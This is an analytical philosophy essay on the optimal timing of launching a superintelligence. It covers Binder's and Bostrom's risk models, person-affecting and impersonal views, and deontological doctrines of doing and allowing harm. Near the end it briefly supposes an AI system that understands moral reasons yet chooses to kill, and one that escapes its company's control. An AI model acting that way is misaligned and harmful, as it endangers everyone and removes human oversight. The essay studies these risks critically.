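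People can also wait, and on the impersonal view they would lose surprisingly little by doing so. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades in settling them loses only a tiny fraction of that time, while a catastrophe could lose all of it. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, since 1% of a billion years is ten million years. The delay would be worth it even though, on his most conservative estimate, each second of delay in settling our region of the universe loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives.

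That figure refers to the total risk, and waiting adds some risk. If only natural hazards threaten us, at one in a million a year, waiting about 10,000 years would cancel a one-percentage-point gain in AI safety. If the non-AI risk is 7% a century, waiting only about 14 years would cancel it. So Bostrom's argument shows that lost time hardly matters, but we can't work out from it how long to wait.

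Binder proposed a simple model in 2021 that answers this question. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes it as trading the background risk that builds up over time against the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. Let *p* be the chance that launching the system causes extinction, and suppose that safety research makes *p* fall at a continuous rate *r*. If the launch succeeds, humanity is safe for good. The aim is to maximise the chance of getting there, which for a launch after *t* years is

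exp(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*).

The first factor is the chance that humanity survives the wait, and the second is the chance that it survives the launch. Each extra year of waiting reduces the first factor by a proportion *m*. It also raises the second by a proportion *rp*/(1 − *p*), because *p* falls by *rp*. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is bigger than the loss. The two are equal when

*p* = *m*/(*m* + *r*),

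and that is the moment to launch. If AI risk is already below this threshold, the best time is now.

Suppose AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current level each year, so that *r* is about 0.105. The results below come from applying Binder's rule to these illustrative numbers, but Binder did not publish them.

| Background risk | AI risk at launch | Wait | Chance of surviving both the wait and the launch |
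|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards at one in a million a year | about 1 in 100,000 | 103 years | 99.99% |
| Natural hazards at the limit of 1 in 14,000 a year | 0.07% | 63 years | 99.5% |
| All non-AI risks at 7% a century | 0.7% | 41 years | 96% |

Choosing the wrong baseline is a fairly small mistake compared with launching immediately, which would give humanity a 50% chance of success. If people waited 103 years because they had overlooked a non-AI risk of 7% a century, they would still have about a 93% chance. Waiting just 20 years would give them about the same chance, because AI risk falls fastest in absolute terms at first.

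The starting level of AI risk affects the length of the wait but not the threshold. If that risk starts at 10%, the median in the latest AI Impacts survey, the wait would be about 88 years with only natural hazards as the alternative and 25 years with all non-AI risks included. Someone who puts AI risk at 0.5% today should launch immediately if the non-AI risk is 7% a century, but wait another 59 years if natural hazards are the only alternative.

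The claim that the two kinds of extinction are equally bad matters much less. If an extinction caused by AI were *w* times as bad as one from background risk, the threshold would be *m*/(*m* + *r*) divided by *w*. If AI extinction were five times as bad, either wait would be about 15 years longer. Adding 62 years, the difference between the 41-year and 103-year waits, would require a *w* of about 720. The *w* of 1.04 from the earlier example of a vast future would add less than five months. Where the background risk is also human-made, the extra weight cancels out.

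So a consequentialist with an impersonal view can accept that extinction by AI is no worse than extinction by asteroid and still want to wait decades to launch it. With safety improving at this rate, the claim favours launching soon only if AI risk is already tiny or the background risk is very high.

### Whether AI would remove the other risks

People usually reply that this comparison treats AI only as a threat, when a safe superintelligence could also deflect asteroids, prevent wars and stop pandemics. Bostrom makes this point in his 2026 paper and thinks the risk from technologies other than AI is likely to increase. He leaves the impersonal analysis for later work and concentrates on people now alive, who have a stronger reason to hurry because they face death from ageing and disease.

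Binder's model already makes the assumption most favorable to the reply, that a successful launch ends all other extinction risk forever. Less complete protection would justify a longer wait. If AI removed only a fraction *f* of the non-AI risk, and the aim were to make humanity last as long as possible on average, the launch threshold would be multiplied by *f*. With a non-AI risk of 7% a century, an AI system that removed half of it would be worth launching at a risk of about 0.34%, and the wait would rise from 41 years to about 47.

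The reply is stronger if the background risk is much higher than Ord thought. With safety improving as in the table, launching at a 10% AI risk would make sense only if the background hazard were about 1.2% a year, which would give humanity roughly a 69% chance of dying out within a century without AI. Launching at a 50% risk would require a background hazard of about 10% a year.

Current forecasts do not suggest anything that high. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid, with AI accounting for about two-thirds of that risk. Other causes account for the remaining five percentage points or so. Converted to a full century, that is close to Ord's 7%, although Ord was estimating the risk of existential catastrophe. If one in ten of the non-AI catastrophes in the experts' forecast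 led to extinction, the non-AI extinction hazard would be about 1 in 14,000 a year, which matches the second row of the table and a wait of 63 years.

Some of the remaining risk may also depend on AI. Some of the forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. If AI helps someone design a virus, the resulting pandemic belongs with the risks AI adds. Counting it as background risk would make AI look more useful than it is, since people could also avoid that risk by not building the system.

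A better argument for launching early is that waiting might not make AI much safer. Suppose AI risk is 10% today and falls by only 0.5% of its remaining level each year. With a non-AI risk of 7% a century, the threshold for launching is about 12.6%, so people should launch immediately. With natural hazards alone, they should wait more than 1,200 years. A consequentialist who expects such slow progress therefore has to decide which risks to count before deciding when to launch. If safety progress stopped completely, then in the model, launching would be better at any AI risk short of certain extinction, even if asteroids and volcanoes were the only other hazards.

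The model also assumes whoever decides when to launch cares about humanity as a whole. A government that put its own risk of being destroyed in a war at 1% a year might use that figure for *m*. If safety improved by 10% a year, that government would be willing to launch at an AI risk of nearly 9%, more than twelve times the level that would be best for humanity if the non-AI extinction risk were 7% a century.

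## Comparing AI risk with the deaths of people now alive

Someone who cares about humanity's whole future can accept a wait of several decades for safer AI, but many people now alive would die before it ended. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out when to launch a superintelligence if only the interests of people who already exist count. He thinks the implications of this person-affecting view are worth exploring, but does not claim that the view is correct.

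On this view, the risk from AI should be compared mainly with the rate at which people already die. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

He therefore objects to comparing AI development with Russian roulette, since people who refuse to play Russian roulette are safe. He instead compares AI development with risky surgery for severe heart disease. Without a bypass, the patient might live several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds, he gains many years in better health. Waiting may also be better for the patient if a more skilful surgeon will soon be available.

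The comparison with surgery is a good reminder that refusing a risk can be dangerous too. But a patient can consent to his own operation, whereas an AI launch would endanger everyone, including people who objected. A failed launch would also kill the patient's children, who would survive a failed operation, and there would be no later generations.

### Where the 97% figure comes from

Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 years left. He supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and lower everyone's death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

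Suppose that launching now has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, and that the only alternative is never to launch. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. At a 90% risk, for example, people could expect 140 more years on average, although nine times out of ten they would all die at once.

When a reader objected to the figure, Bostrom replied that he meant launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%, if his assumptions are right, not that a 97% risk was acceptable. The calculation doesn't account for who gets the extra years, and it counts the thousandth year of life as worth as much as the fortieth.

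The threshold is much lower if medicine improves less. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, launching it would be worthwhile only if the risk were below 33%, or below 67% if life also became twice as good.

Bostrom counts a death from AI the same as a death from old age. To see how much this matters, suppose that losing 40 years to an AI system is *k* times as bad as losing them to ageing. A successful launch gains each person 1,360 years on average, so launching is worthwhile if

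(1 − *x*) × 1,360 > *x* × 40*k*.

If *k* is five, the threshold falls only from 97% to 87%, but it falls from 33% to 9% if success would bring just 20 extra years. So people who disagree about whether killing is worse than letting die might agree about a gamble on a thousand years of life but disagree sharply about a gamble on 20 extra years.

### How long to wait

People can also wait for safer AI, as the heart patient can wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom's basic timing model uses four numbers:

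- *m*₀ is the yearly hazard rate of death for a person now alive, before the launch. A life expectancy of 40 years makes it 1/40, or 0.025.
- *m*₁ is the same rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.0007.
- *p*₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r*, as in Binder's model, is the rate at which safety research reduces that chance, about 0.105 if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

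If the launch happens after *t* years, a person now alive can expect to live for

[1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*)]/*m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*) × [1 − *p*₀exp(−*rt*)]/*m*₁

more years. The first term counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Waiting makes success more likely but leaves fewer people alive to enjoy it. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after

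*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years. If the quantity in square brackets is one or less, the best time is now.

If the risk today is 50% and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the quantity in brackets is 0.5 × 0.130/0.0243, or about 2.7. Its natural logarithm is 0.99, and dividing by 0.105 gives a wait of about 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19%.

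With the same starting risk and safety progress, the best wait for humanity as a whole is 41 years if the non-AI extinction risk is 7% a century. The table compares the two launch dates with launching now, using Bostrom's formula for life expectancy and the 7% figure for humanity's chance of survival.

| Launch date | Risk that the launch kills everyone | Remaining life expectancy of people now alive | Humanity's chance of surviving the wait and the launch |
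|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 700 years | 50% |
| In 9.4 years | 19% | about 910 years | 81% |
| In 41 years | 0.7% | about 520 years | 96% |

People who care only about their own life expectancy would rather launch AI today, at a 50% risk of killing everyone, than wait 41 years. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would find that absurd. The two disagree about whose lives to count, but they could still agree that a death is equally bad whatever causes it.

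The best wait is longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace. With a starting risk of 80%, it is about two years if research removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, and 14 years if it removes 10%. If research removes only 0.1% a year, it is best not to wait, because people would die of old age before AI became much safer.

The constant hazard rate of 2.5% a year is a simplification that exaggerates the harm of waiting. It would mean about 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, more than three times the actual number, because most people are young and likely to die later. With today's actual death rate, the formula gives a wait of about 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch falls to 6%. The best date is probably between the two, because the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged.

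### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom then adds further considerations one at a time. The waits below come from his tables and assume that research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. He gives the 97% threshold in the second column, and the other three follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never to launch | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
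|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same, and life after the launch is twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same again, with aversion to risk | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting reduces the 97% figure the most. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, because most of it lies in the distant future. The 40 years that people can expect now are worth about 18. The potential gain is then less than twice what people stand to lose, which lowers the threshold to 44% and makes the weight given to killing matter far more. If a death from AI is five times as bad as a death from ageing, the threshold drops further, to about 14%.

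A better life after launch is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and 10% yearly safety progress, launching immediately is never best if the risk is above about 34%, however good life would become. This is because a better future also makes it more important to survive the launch, and a short wait improves the odds of surviving.

A better life can also reverse the effect of discounting on the best wait. If the risk starts at 50% and life would be no better than now, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life would be twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people dislike postponing the improvement.

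Risk aversion matters because few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom uses health economics estimates that imply doubling the length of a life makes it only about 67% more valuable. This favors more caution, but it adds less than two years to any of the waits in the table.

### Different dates for different people

A single launch date cannot suit everyone. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that the model assumes after a successful launch. If she waits ten years, her chance of dying in the meantime is under 1%, while an AI risk that starts at 50% falls to about 17%. For someone who expects to live only ten more years, the basic formula gives a wait of about four months.

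Many theories of justice give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom thinks this favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose, and the old and ill are less likely to survive a delay. He rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, that the young have the stronger claim because someone who has already had 70 good years loses little by dying. He argues that old age now often brings illness and loneliness, so people mistake the low value of years spent in that condition for a low value of all years after 70. He also cites a 1998 study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

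His argument explains why an 80-year-old might want to live to 200, but not how to weigh that wish against a child's interest in reaching 20, which an early launch would put at risk.

### A short pause at the end

In the basic model, safety research progresses steadily. Bostrom thinks progress would speed up once developers had a finished system to study, then slow down as they ran out of easy improvements. He therefore separates the years before the system exists from a deliberate pause between building it and releasing it widely.

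In one of his scenarios, the technology is five years away, and until then research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. Once the system exists, the rate rises to 70% a year for about four months, then drops to 25% a year for the next twelve, then to 5%, and later to 2%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, the length of the two fast periods, and the risk at launch would be about 20%.

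If developers could skip the first five years, Bostrom's results favour skipping them and still pausing for 1.3 years, although the launch would then carry a risk of about 26%. He sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." This advice depends on his guess about when research makes the fastest progress, which he does not support with measurements. If research did not progress in a burst once the system was finished, people would have less reason to hurry towards it.

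He also considers safety tests, which dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones. Developers who can run such tests do better to base the launch date on the results than to fix it in advance. The tests he models can usually distinguish a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

### Growth and longer lives

People might expect AI to bring faster economic growth as well as longer lives. The economist Charles Jones studied this growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises the model, a utilitarian planner chooses how long to run an AI that boosts growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility.

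A simplified version shows why. Suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly extinction risk. Suppose also that a year of life is worth five times a person's current annual consumption. The planner maximises the chance that people survive multiplied by how good their lives would then be. If every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, the planner should run the AI for 50 years and accept a total extinction risk of about 39%. If each doubling improves life by only half as much as the one before, the planner should stop after about six years, at a total risk of about 6%.

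Jones also found that the planner should accept far more risk if AI lowers death rates, because rich people gain little from more consumption but still gain a great deal from an extra year of good life. In the second case above, even unlimited consumption would make a year of life only 20% better, so it could not justify a one-off extinction risk above about 17%. Doubling the length of everyone's remaining life would make it twice as valuable, and could justify a risk of up to 50%.

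The case for taking large risks therefore depends mainly on AI's ability to extend lives. A company that expected its system to make people rich but not slow their aging would have a much weaker argument.

### Whether earlier generations should have gambled

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the online forum where Bostrom posted his paper, objected that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything for a tiny chance of immortality. If they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago.

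Suppose alchemists in 1400 had an elixir that, if released into the air, had a 5% chance of giving everyone another 1,400 years and a 95% chance of killing everyone. With the elixir, people could expect 70 more years on average, far more than without it. By the simple calculation, they should have released it, and almost certainly none of us would have been born.

A strict defender of the person-affecting view could accept this, because people who are never born do not miss anything. Bostrom replied more cautiously that the view might be one part of a more plausible morality, and that studying the parts separately is useful. He had already written several papers from the impersonal perspective. He also thought governments act more as if they wanted to benefit current citizens than as if every possible future person counted equally. They spend much less on preventing climate change and storing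 nuclear waste than on amenities for people now alive, and they often leave large debts to later generations.

Habryka granted that governments do not care about future people as much as living ones, but pointed out that this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died, and was confident that nearly all would call it a catastrophe. Bostrom's examples do not refute this point, because a government can spend most of its budget on living people and still think it terrible for humanity to end with them.

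Another commenter defended the focus on living people. If more than 10²³ future people might exist and each has significant moral weight, the billions now alive count for almost nothing by comparison. He thought no moral theory with that result was worth taking seriously. But a theory can give future people some weight without giving them that much.

A third commenter changed Bostrom's basic model to give future generations a small weight, supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for them. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the launch moves from 8 months away to 11 years away, and life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008. The delay lowers the risk that humanity dies in the launch from about 19% to about 6%.

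### The wish that humanity continue

Even someone who counts only existing people has to consider what those people want. The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the calculation leaves out most of what they want. People want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Some also want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom replied that his paper does discuss concern for children, and that concern for elderly parents pulls the other way. He thought AI could help people understand the world better. He said the wish that the world not end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had put off. This last reply does not quite work, because a view that counts existing people's interests can count those of a living woman who wants humanity to continue, at least if getting what she wants is part of what makes her life go well.

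The strength of this wish is harder to judge. The commenter who defended the focus on living people thought the wish was weak, citing falling birth rates and rising carbon emissions. He also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. He concluded that most people care much more about whether their parents will die or they themselves will get Alzheimer's disease.

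Birth rates are weak evidence, because someone may decide not to have a child for reasons of money or health and still want humanity to continue. Emissions are better evidence, because people accept harm to later generations in exchange for cheaper energy, but few people burn fuel believing that it will kill everyone. Even if the wish for humanity to continue is much weaker than a person's desire to stay alive, it could still justify some delay, as the 10% example shows.

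### Longer lives without superintelligence

The calculation also assumes that people cannot live much longer unless someone launches a superintelligence. Several commenters objected that ordinary medicine, or AI systems designed only for medical research, might slow ageing first. Others mentioned cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them.

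Such advances would make little difference to the choice between launching now and never launching. If medicine alone doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the threshold would fall only from 97% to 94%. The advances would matter much more for when to launch. If medicine halved the yearly death rate, the 9.4-year wait in the earlier example would lengthen to about 15 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 10%.

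Bostrom considers a much larger improvement, in which people's death rate falls to the post-launch level before the launch. In a scenario where the technology is available now and the starting risk is 80%, his best pause rises from 6.3 years to 18, or to 34 if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%. One commenter complained that he shows how much such a breakthrough would matter but never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom replied, without giving a probability, that progress in longevity medicine had been slow and that very few people sign up for cryonics. He also thought that AI short of superintelligence might speed up medical research, which would be a reason to pause late, after those benefits had begun to arrive.

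That is a reasonable argument for not stopping medical AI now. But if people come to expect a medical breakthrough, they can wait longer before launching anything that might kill them. Companies could also develop the medical systems without rushing to build the dangerous one.

### How much depends on the 1,400 years

Some readers thought the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary. One said choosing a million or a billion years would favour immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed the number was somewhat arbitrary, but said larger figures would not have this effect in his fuller models.

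It does not even happen in his basic timing model when safety is improving at a reasonable rate. In the example with a 50% starting risk, raising post-launch life expectancy from 1,400 years to a billion shortens the best wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1. But if a successful launch raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, people should wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%. So the best wait depends much more on whether superintelligence would cure ageing than on how long people would live if it did.

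Another commenter asked who would get the treatment. If only 3,000 billionaires received the extra 1,360 years, the world's average remaining life would rise by less than five hours. If half of humanity received them, the average would be 720 years, and launching now would still be better than never launching as long as the risk was no more than 94%. But the average would not reflect that the other half faced the same risk of death and gained nothing from success.

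The model also assumes that life after a launch is worth living for everyone who survives. One critic imagined a small group using obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Someone who expected that might prefer to die naturally at 80, and living for 1,400 years would make the outcome worse.

### A certain death for 97% of people

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the chance of extinction in his models could more generally represent the share of humanity that dies in a launch. A commenter used this to describe a disturbing case in which launching a system would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the other 3% another 1,400 years. Average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42, the same expected gain as from a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would think the launch monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future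 generations should prefer it to the gamble on extinction, because the survivors could have children.

Bostrom gave two reasons to treat the cases differently. The random killing would leave people with very unequal lifespans, and some people object to unequal results even when everyone had the same chance. He also said that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results were equally good.

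Inequality can explain only part of the reaction, since a failed launch that kills everyone has the same outcome for all. His second reason is more important, but a consequentialist who counts only deaths and years of life cannot use it, because it assumes that how people die matters as well as how many die. It also treats the launch of a superintelligence as something people merely allow, although the engineers who build and launch the system are plainly acting.

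## Duties not to cause harm, and whether a pause on AI causes it

Many deontologists accept the *doctrine of doing and allowing*, which holds that causing a harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent one. They therefore think that engineers who launch a dangerous AI system need a stronger justification than a society that lets people go on dying of old age. Some opponents of a pause on AI apply a similar principle to the pause itself, arguing that a government that forbids a life-saving technology also does something to the people who then die.

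### Foot's rescue cases

In *Killing and Letting Die*, Philippa Foot imagined two rescues. In Rescue I, you are driving to save five people from the rising tide when you hear of one person in danger somewhere else. You do not have time to save all six, so you leave him to die. In Rescue II, the one person is trapped on the narrow road to the beach. He will be all right if you stop, but you can reach the five in time only by driving over him. In both cases, if you drive on, one person dies and five live. Foot thought you may drive on in Rescue I but not in Rescue II.

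Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by asking where the fatal sequence of events came from. People do harm when they start such a sequence or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped, and they allow harm when they let a sequence run or remove an obstacle that would have halted it. Nobody started ageing, whereas a company that launches a lethal AI system starts a new fatal sequence. Foot also thought we may divert a flood towards fewer people but may not start a flood to put out a fire, even if the fire would kill more people than the flood. Launching a dangerous AI system to end ageing looks like starting a flood to put out a fire.

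Another of her examples is even closer to the case of AI. We may not knowingly expose one person to deadly fumes while making a substance that would save many others, even if the fumes are only a by-product. AI developers know only that their work might kill people, but that uncertainty doesn't mean they would merely be allowing the deaths rather than causing them.

In all these cases, however, the person who would die gains nothing from the rescue. With AI, the people who stand to gain are mostly the same people who stand to lose. An 80-year-old might gladly accept some risk from the fumes to get the drug. Foot's examples therefore apply best to people with little to gain from an early launch, such as healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries.

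The philosopher Frances Kamm offers a test for people who think the doctrine has exceptions. Most people believe a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. But if there are five people on each track, Kamm thinks it is clear that the bystander must leave the trolley alone, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This supports the earlier verdict against an AI system that removes only as much extinction risk as it adds.

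### Why causing a death might be harder to justify

Foot connected the distinction with two kinds of rights people have, rights against interference and rights to help. Interfering with someone usually takes more justification than not helping them. This does not explain why interference should be harder to justify.

Warren Quinn answered that a person's body has to belong to him. If you were allowed to run over the man on the road whenever other people stood to gain more than he stood to lose, his refusal would never protect him. Whether you could run him over would depend only on the gains and losses. Quinn thought that such a man would have no real say over his body, which would in effect belong to the community.

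Bostrom's simplest calculation treats people this way, because it favours any launch that raises average life expectancy, whatever a particular person thinks about the danger.

Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn had not explained what is special about rights against interference. If people only need some protected say over their bodies, we could instead give priority to rights over the upper half of the body. Fiona Woollard has tried to answer this objection using the idea of *imposition*, in which one person's needs or behaviour intrude on what belongs to another. Other people can impose on me by harming my body or by requiring me to use it for their benefit. If my body is to be mine, I need protection against both, so others must have a duty not to harm me and I must have some freedom not to help them.

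On Woollard's view, launching a superintelligence that killed people would impose on everyone it killed. A duty to build superintelligence would also impose on the people who had to build it. Companies that voluntarily stopped work on it would not wrong the old and the sick unless they had promised them something.

A review of Woollard's book, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, objects that her account seems to miss some clear cases of doing harm. But one can accept the doctrine of doing and allowing without a complete theory of it, and rejecting it also causes problems. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, argues that without the doctrine, morality would either let us kill to protect our personal projects or demand constant sacrifices to save other people. A government that treated deaths from ageing as it treats killings could hardly justify building a concert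 hall. Some consequentialists accept the demand for constant sacrifice, but few people live by it.

### Breaking a duty once to prevent worse

Thomas Nagel explained constraints as agent-relative reasons in his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*. In his example, your friends are badly hurt in a car crash on a lonely road. The only person nearby with a car has locked herself in the bathroom in fright, and you could make her hand over the keys by twisting her small grandchild's arm. Nagel thought that a sore arm was clearly a smaller evil than your friends' injuries, but that you still have a reason not to twist it, which concerns what *you* would be doing to the child.

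In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler asked why, if killing is so terrible, you may not kill one person to prevent two other killings. The badness of killing cannot explain this constraint by itself, because obeying it in such a case leads to more killings.

Bruns (2021), in a doctoral thesis, divides the puzzle in two. The first part is about rationality, since it seems odd to value something yet refuse to protect more of it. A deontologist can answer by basing the constraint on a value that reducing the number of violations would not promote. But this answer makes the second part harder, because when many people face death, caring about anything except reducing the number of deaths can look callous. Bruns replies that a person's moral standing takes priority over what happens to her. This reply could be developed by arguing that if anyone may be sacrificed to prevent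 more killings, everyone has a lower standing, including the people saved.

Extinction is a difficult case for this reply because it would leave nobody with any standing. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five can at least say that the world still contains people whom nobody may use that way.

Like Dougherty, Kieran Setiya denies in *Must Consequentialists Kill?* (2018) that constraints have to be agent-relative. Suppose you are watching a surgeon who could kill one patient to save five. Setiya thinks that if it would be wrong for her to operate, you should not hope that she does it anyway. His general principle is that if you should not harm one person in a way that benefits others, you generally should not want anyone else to do so either. The philosopher Richard Chappell, who was persuaded by this part of the argument, quotes the principle in *Iterating Badness in the Paradox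 of Deontology* (2017).

Everyone then has the same preference, no matter who the surgeon is. Setiya defines consequentialism as the view that you should choose an action whose consequences you ought to prefer, and that what you ought to prefer does not depend on who you are. A consequentialist in this sense can therefore refuse to kill one person to save five. Chappell rejects the definition as both too strong and too weak in *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017). A welfarist cannot use Setiya's argument in any case, since five deaths usually involve a greater loss of well-being than one.

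Douglas Portmore, in *Consequentializing Constraints*, finds views like Setiya's and Dougherty's deeply implausible. He thinks that, other things being equal, each of us ought to prefer that someone else break a promise than that we do, and notes that even Setiya suggests this. Cox and Hammerton (2021), in *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints*, argue that the proposal misses some features of constraints.

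This dispute affects who has a reason to object to an AI launch more than it affects whether the launch is wrong. If Setiya's critics are right, the company may have a reason to hold back that the public does not share.

### The less careful rival

A careful company might defend a launch by pointing to a less careful rival. Suppose its own system has a 5% chance of killing everyone, the rival's has a 20% chance, and the rival will certainly launch unless the careful company launches first. If launching first stops the rival, the total risk falls from 20% to 5%. If it doesn't, people face both systems and the risk rises to 24%, assuming that the two could fail independently and the first gives no protection against the second. On these numbers, the careful company's launch makes people safer only if it reduces the rival's chance of launching from 100% to below about 79%.

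A company that reduces the risk is still doing something dangerous. In Howard-Snyder's example, an assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, stands ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Victor would probably have died whatever Sassan did, but Sassan clearly kills him. Woollard concludes that people can do harm that would have happened without them. So if a company's AI system causes deaths, the fact that someone else would have caused them does not mean the company merely allowed them.

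Sassan could also have turned his gun on Baxter. Similarly, a company with enough money and influence to win the race may be able to support a law that would stop both it and its rival. If it could do so without unreasonable sacrifice, the rival's presence is little excuse for launching.

But the company has one good defence that Sassan lacks. Suppose Baxter's gun is certain to kill Victor, Sassan's works only one time in four, and Baxter will walk away once Sassan has fired. If Sassan shoots to give Victor a better chance of surviving, and has no safer way to stop Baxter, Victor should be glad that he does. Sassan still kills Victor if the gun works, but it is hard to see what Victor could complain about.

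This is also why the rival case differs from Scheffler's puzzle. In the puzzle, one person dies so that others can live, whereas in the rival case the same people face a smaller danger instead of a larger one. A plausible version of the doctrine would make the special objection to doing harm depend on whether someone's behaviour raised the victim's risk.

Defenders of the doctrine have another reason to want some such limit. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that almost anything we do may set off a chain of events that harms somebody in the distant future, so a strong duty not to do harm would have us do as little as possible. Charlotte Unruh answers by making the doctrine's force depend on whether an action raises anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Mogensen and MacAskill think that appealing to the unforeseeable good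 we may do does not solve the problem, because doing good has no special importance to match that of doing harm (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). If they are right, a company gets no extra moral credit for being the one that saves lives, although it needs an extra justification for being the one that endangers them.

The careful company's defence therefore depends on a forecast about its rival, and the company has a strong motive to get that forecast wrong. Its rivals can make the same forecast. Two companies whose systems each carry a 10% risk might each launch to stop the other from launching, both fail, and together create a 19% risk.

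### Deaths that nobody intended

AI developers would not be trying to kill anyone, and some deontologists think this matters a great deal. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, a harm that someone aims at is harder to justify than one he merely foresees. Nagel's explanation of constraints belongs to this tradition. If you twist the child's arm and he does not scream loudly enough, you have to twist harder, so his pain guides what you do. Harm does not guide an AI company's actions in this way, and the company would be delighted if its system turned out to be harmless.

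So Nagel's account gives at most a weak objection to a risky launch. Foot's account gives a stronger one, because she thought we may not start a fatal sequence even when the death is not our aim. The maker of the life-saving substance does not want the fumes to poison anyone, but still may not release them. A good motive can make a developer less blameworthy than a murderer, but it does not by itself make the launch permissible.

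It might matter more that the AI system would choose to kill. We don't usually say that parents have killed the people their adult son murders, because he decided to do it. If an AI system understood moral reasons and ignored them, its makers might seem not to have killed its victims either. But the comparison is poor if the makers knew beforehand that there was a serious chance of this. They would then be more like a man who releases a tiger in a playground, who cannot excuse himself by pointing out that the tiger chose whom to attack.

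Quinn's account of doing harm also covers some harm that people cause through machines. He imagined that you are on a train, on your way to rescue some drowning people, when you see a man tied to the track. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to arrive in time. Quinn thought that you kill the man, since the train is serving your purpose. A company that left a dangerous system running because it was making progress on ageing would be in a similar position. If the system had escaped and no longer did anything the company wanted, failing to stop it might only be allowing harm, though the company would still have built and released it.

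Philosophers have not settled how the doctrine applies to machines that make decisions. Kamm thinks machines can violate a victim's moral status just as people can, so reasons against killing that are based on the victim apply to both. Reasons based on the killer's point of view might not apply to a machine without experiences. Woollard thinks the responsibility of designers and users depends partly on norms that society has yet to establish. An AI company can take little comfort from either view, because Kamm's victim-based reasons still apply to killings by its machines, and society could decide to hold designers fully responsible.

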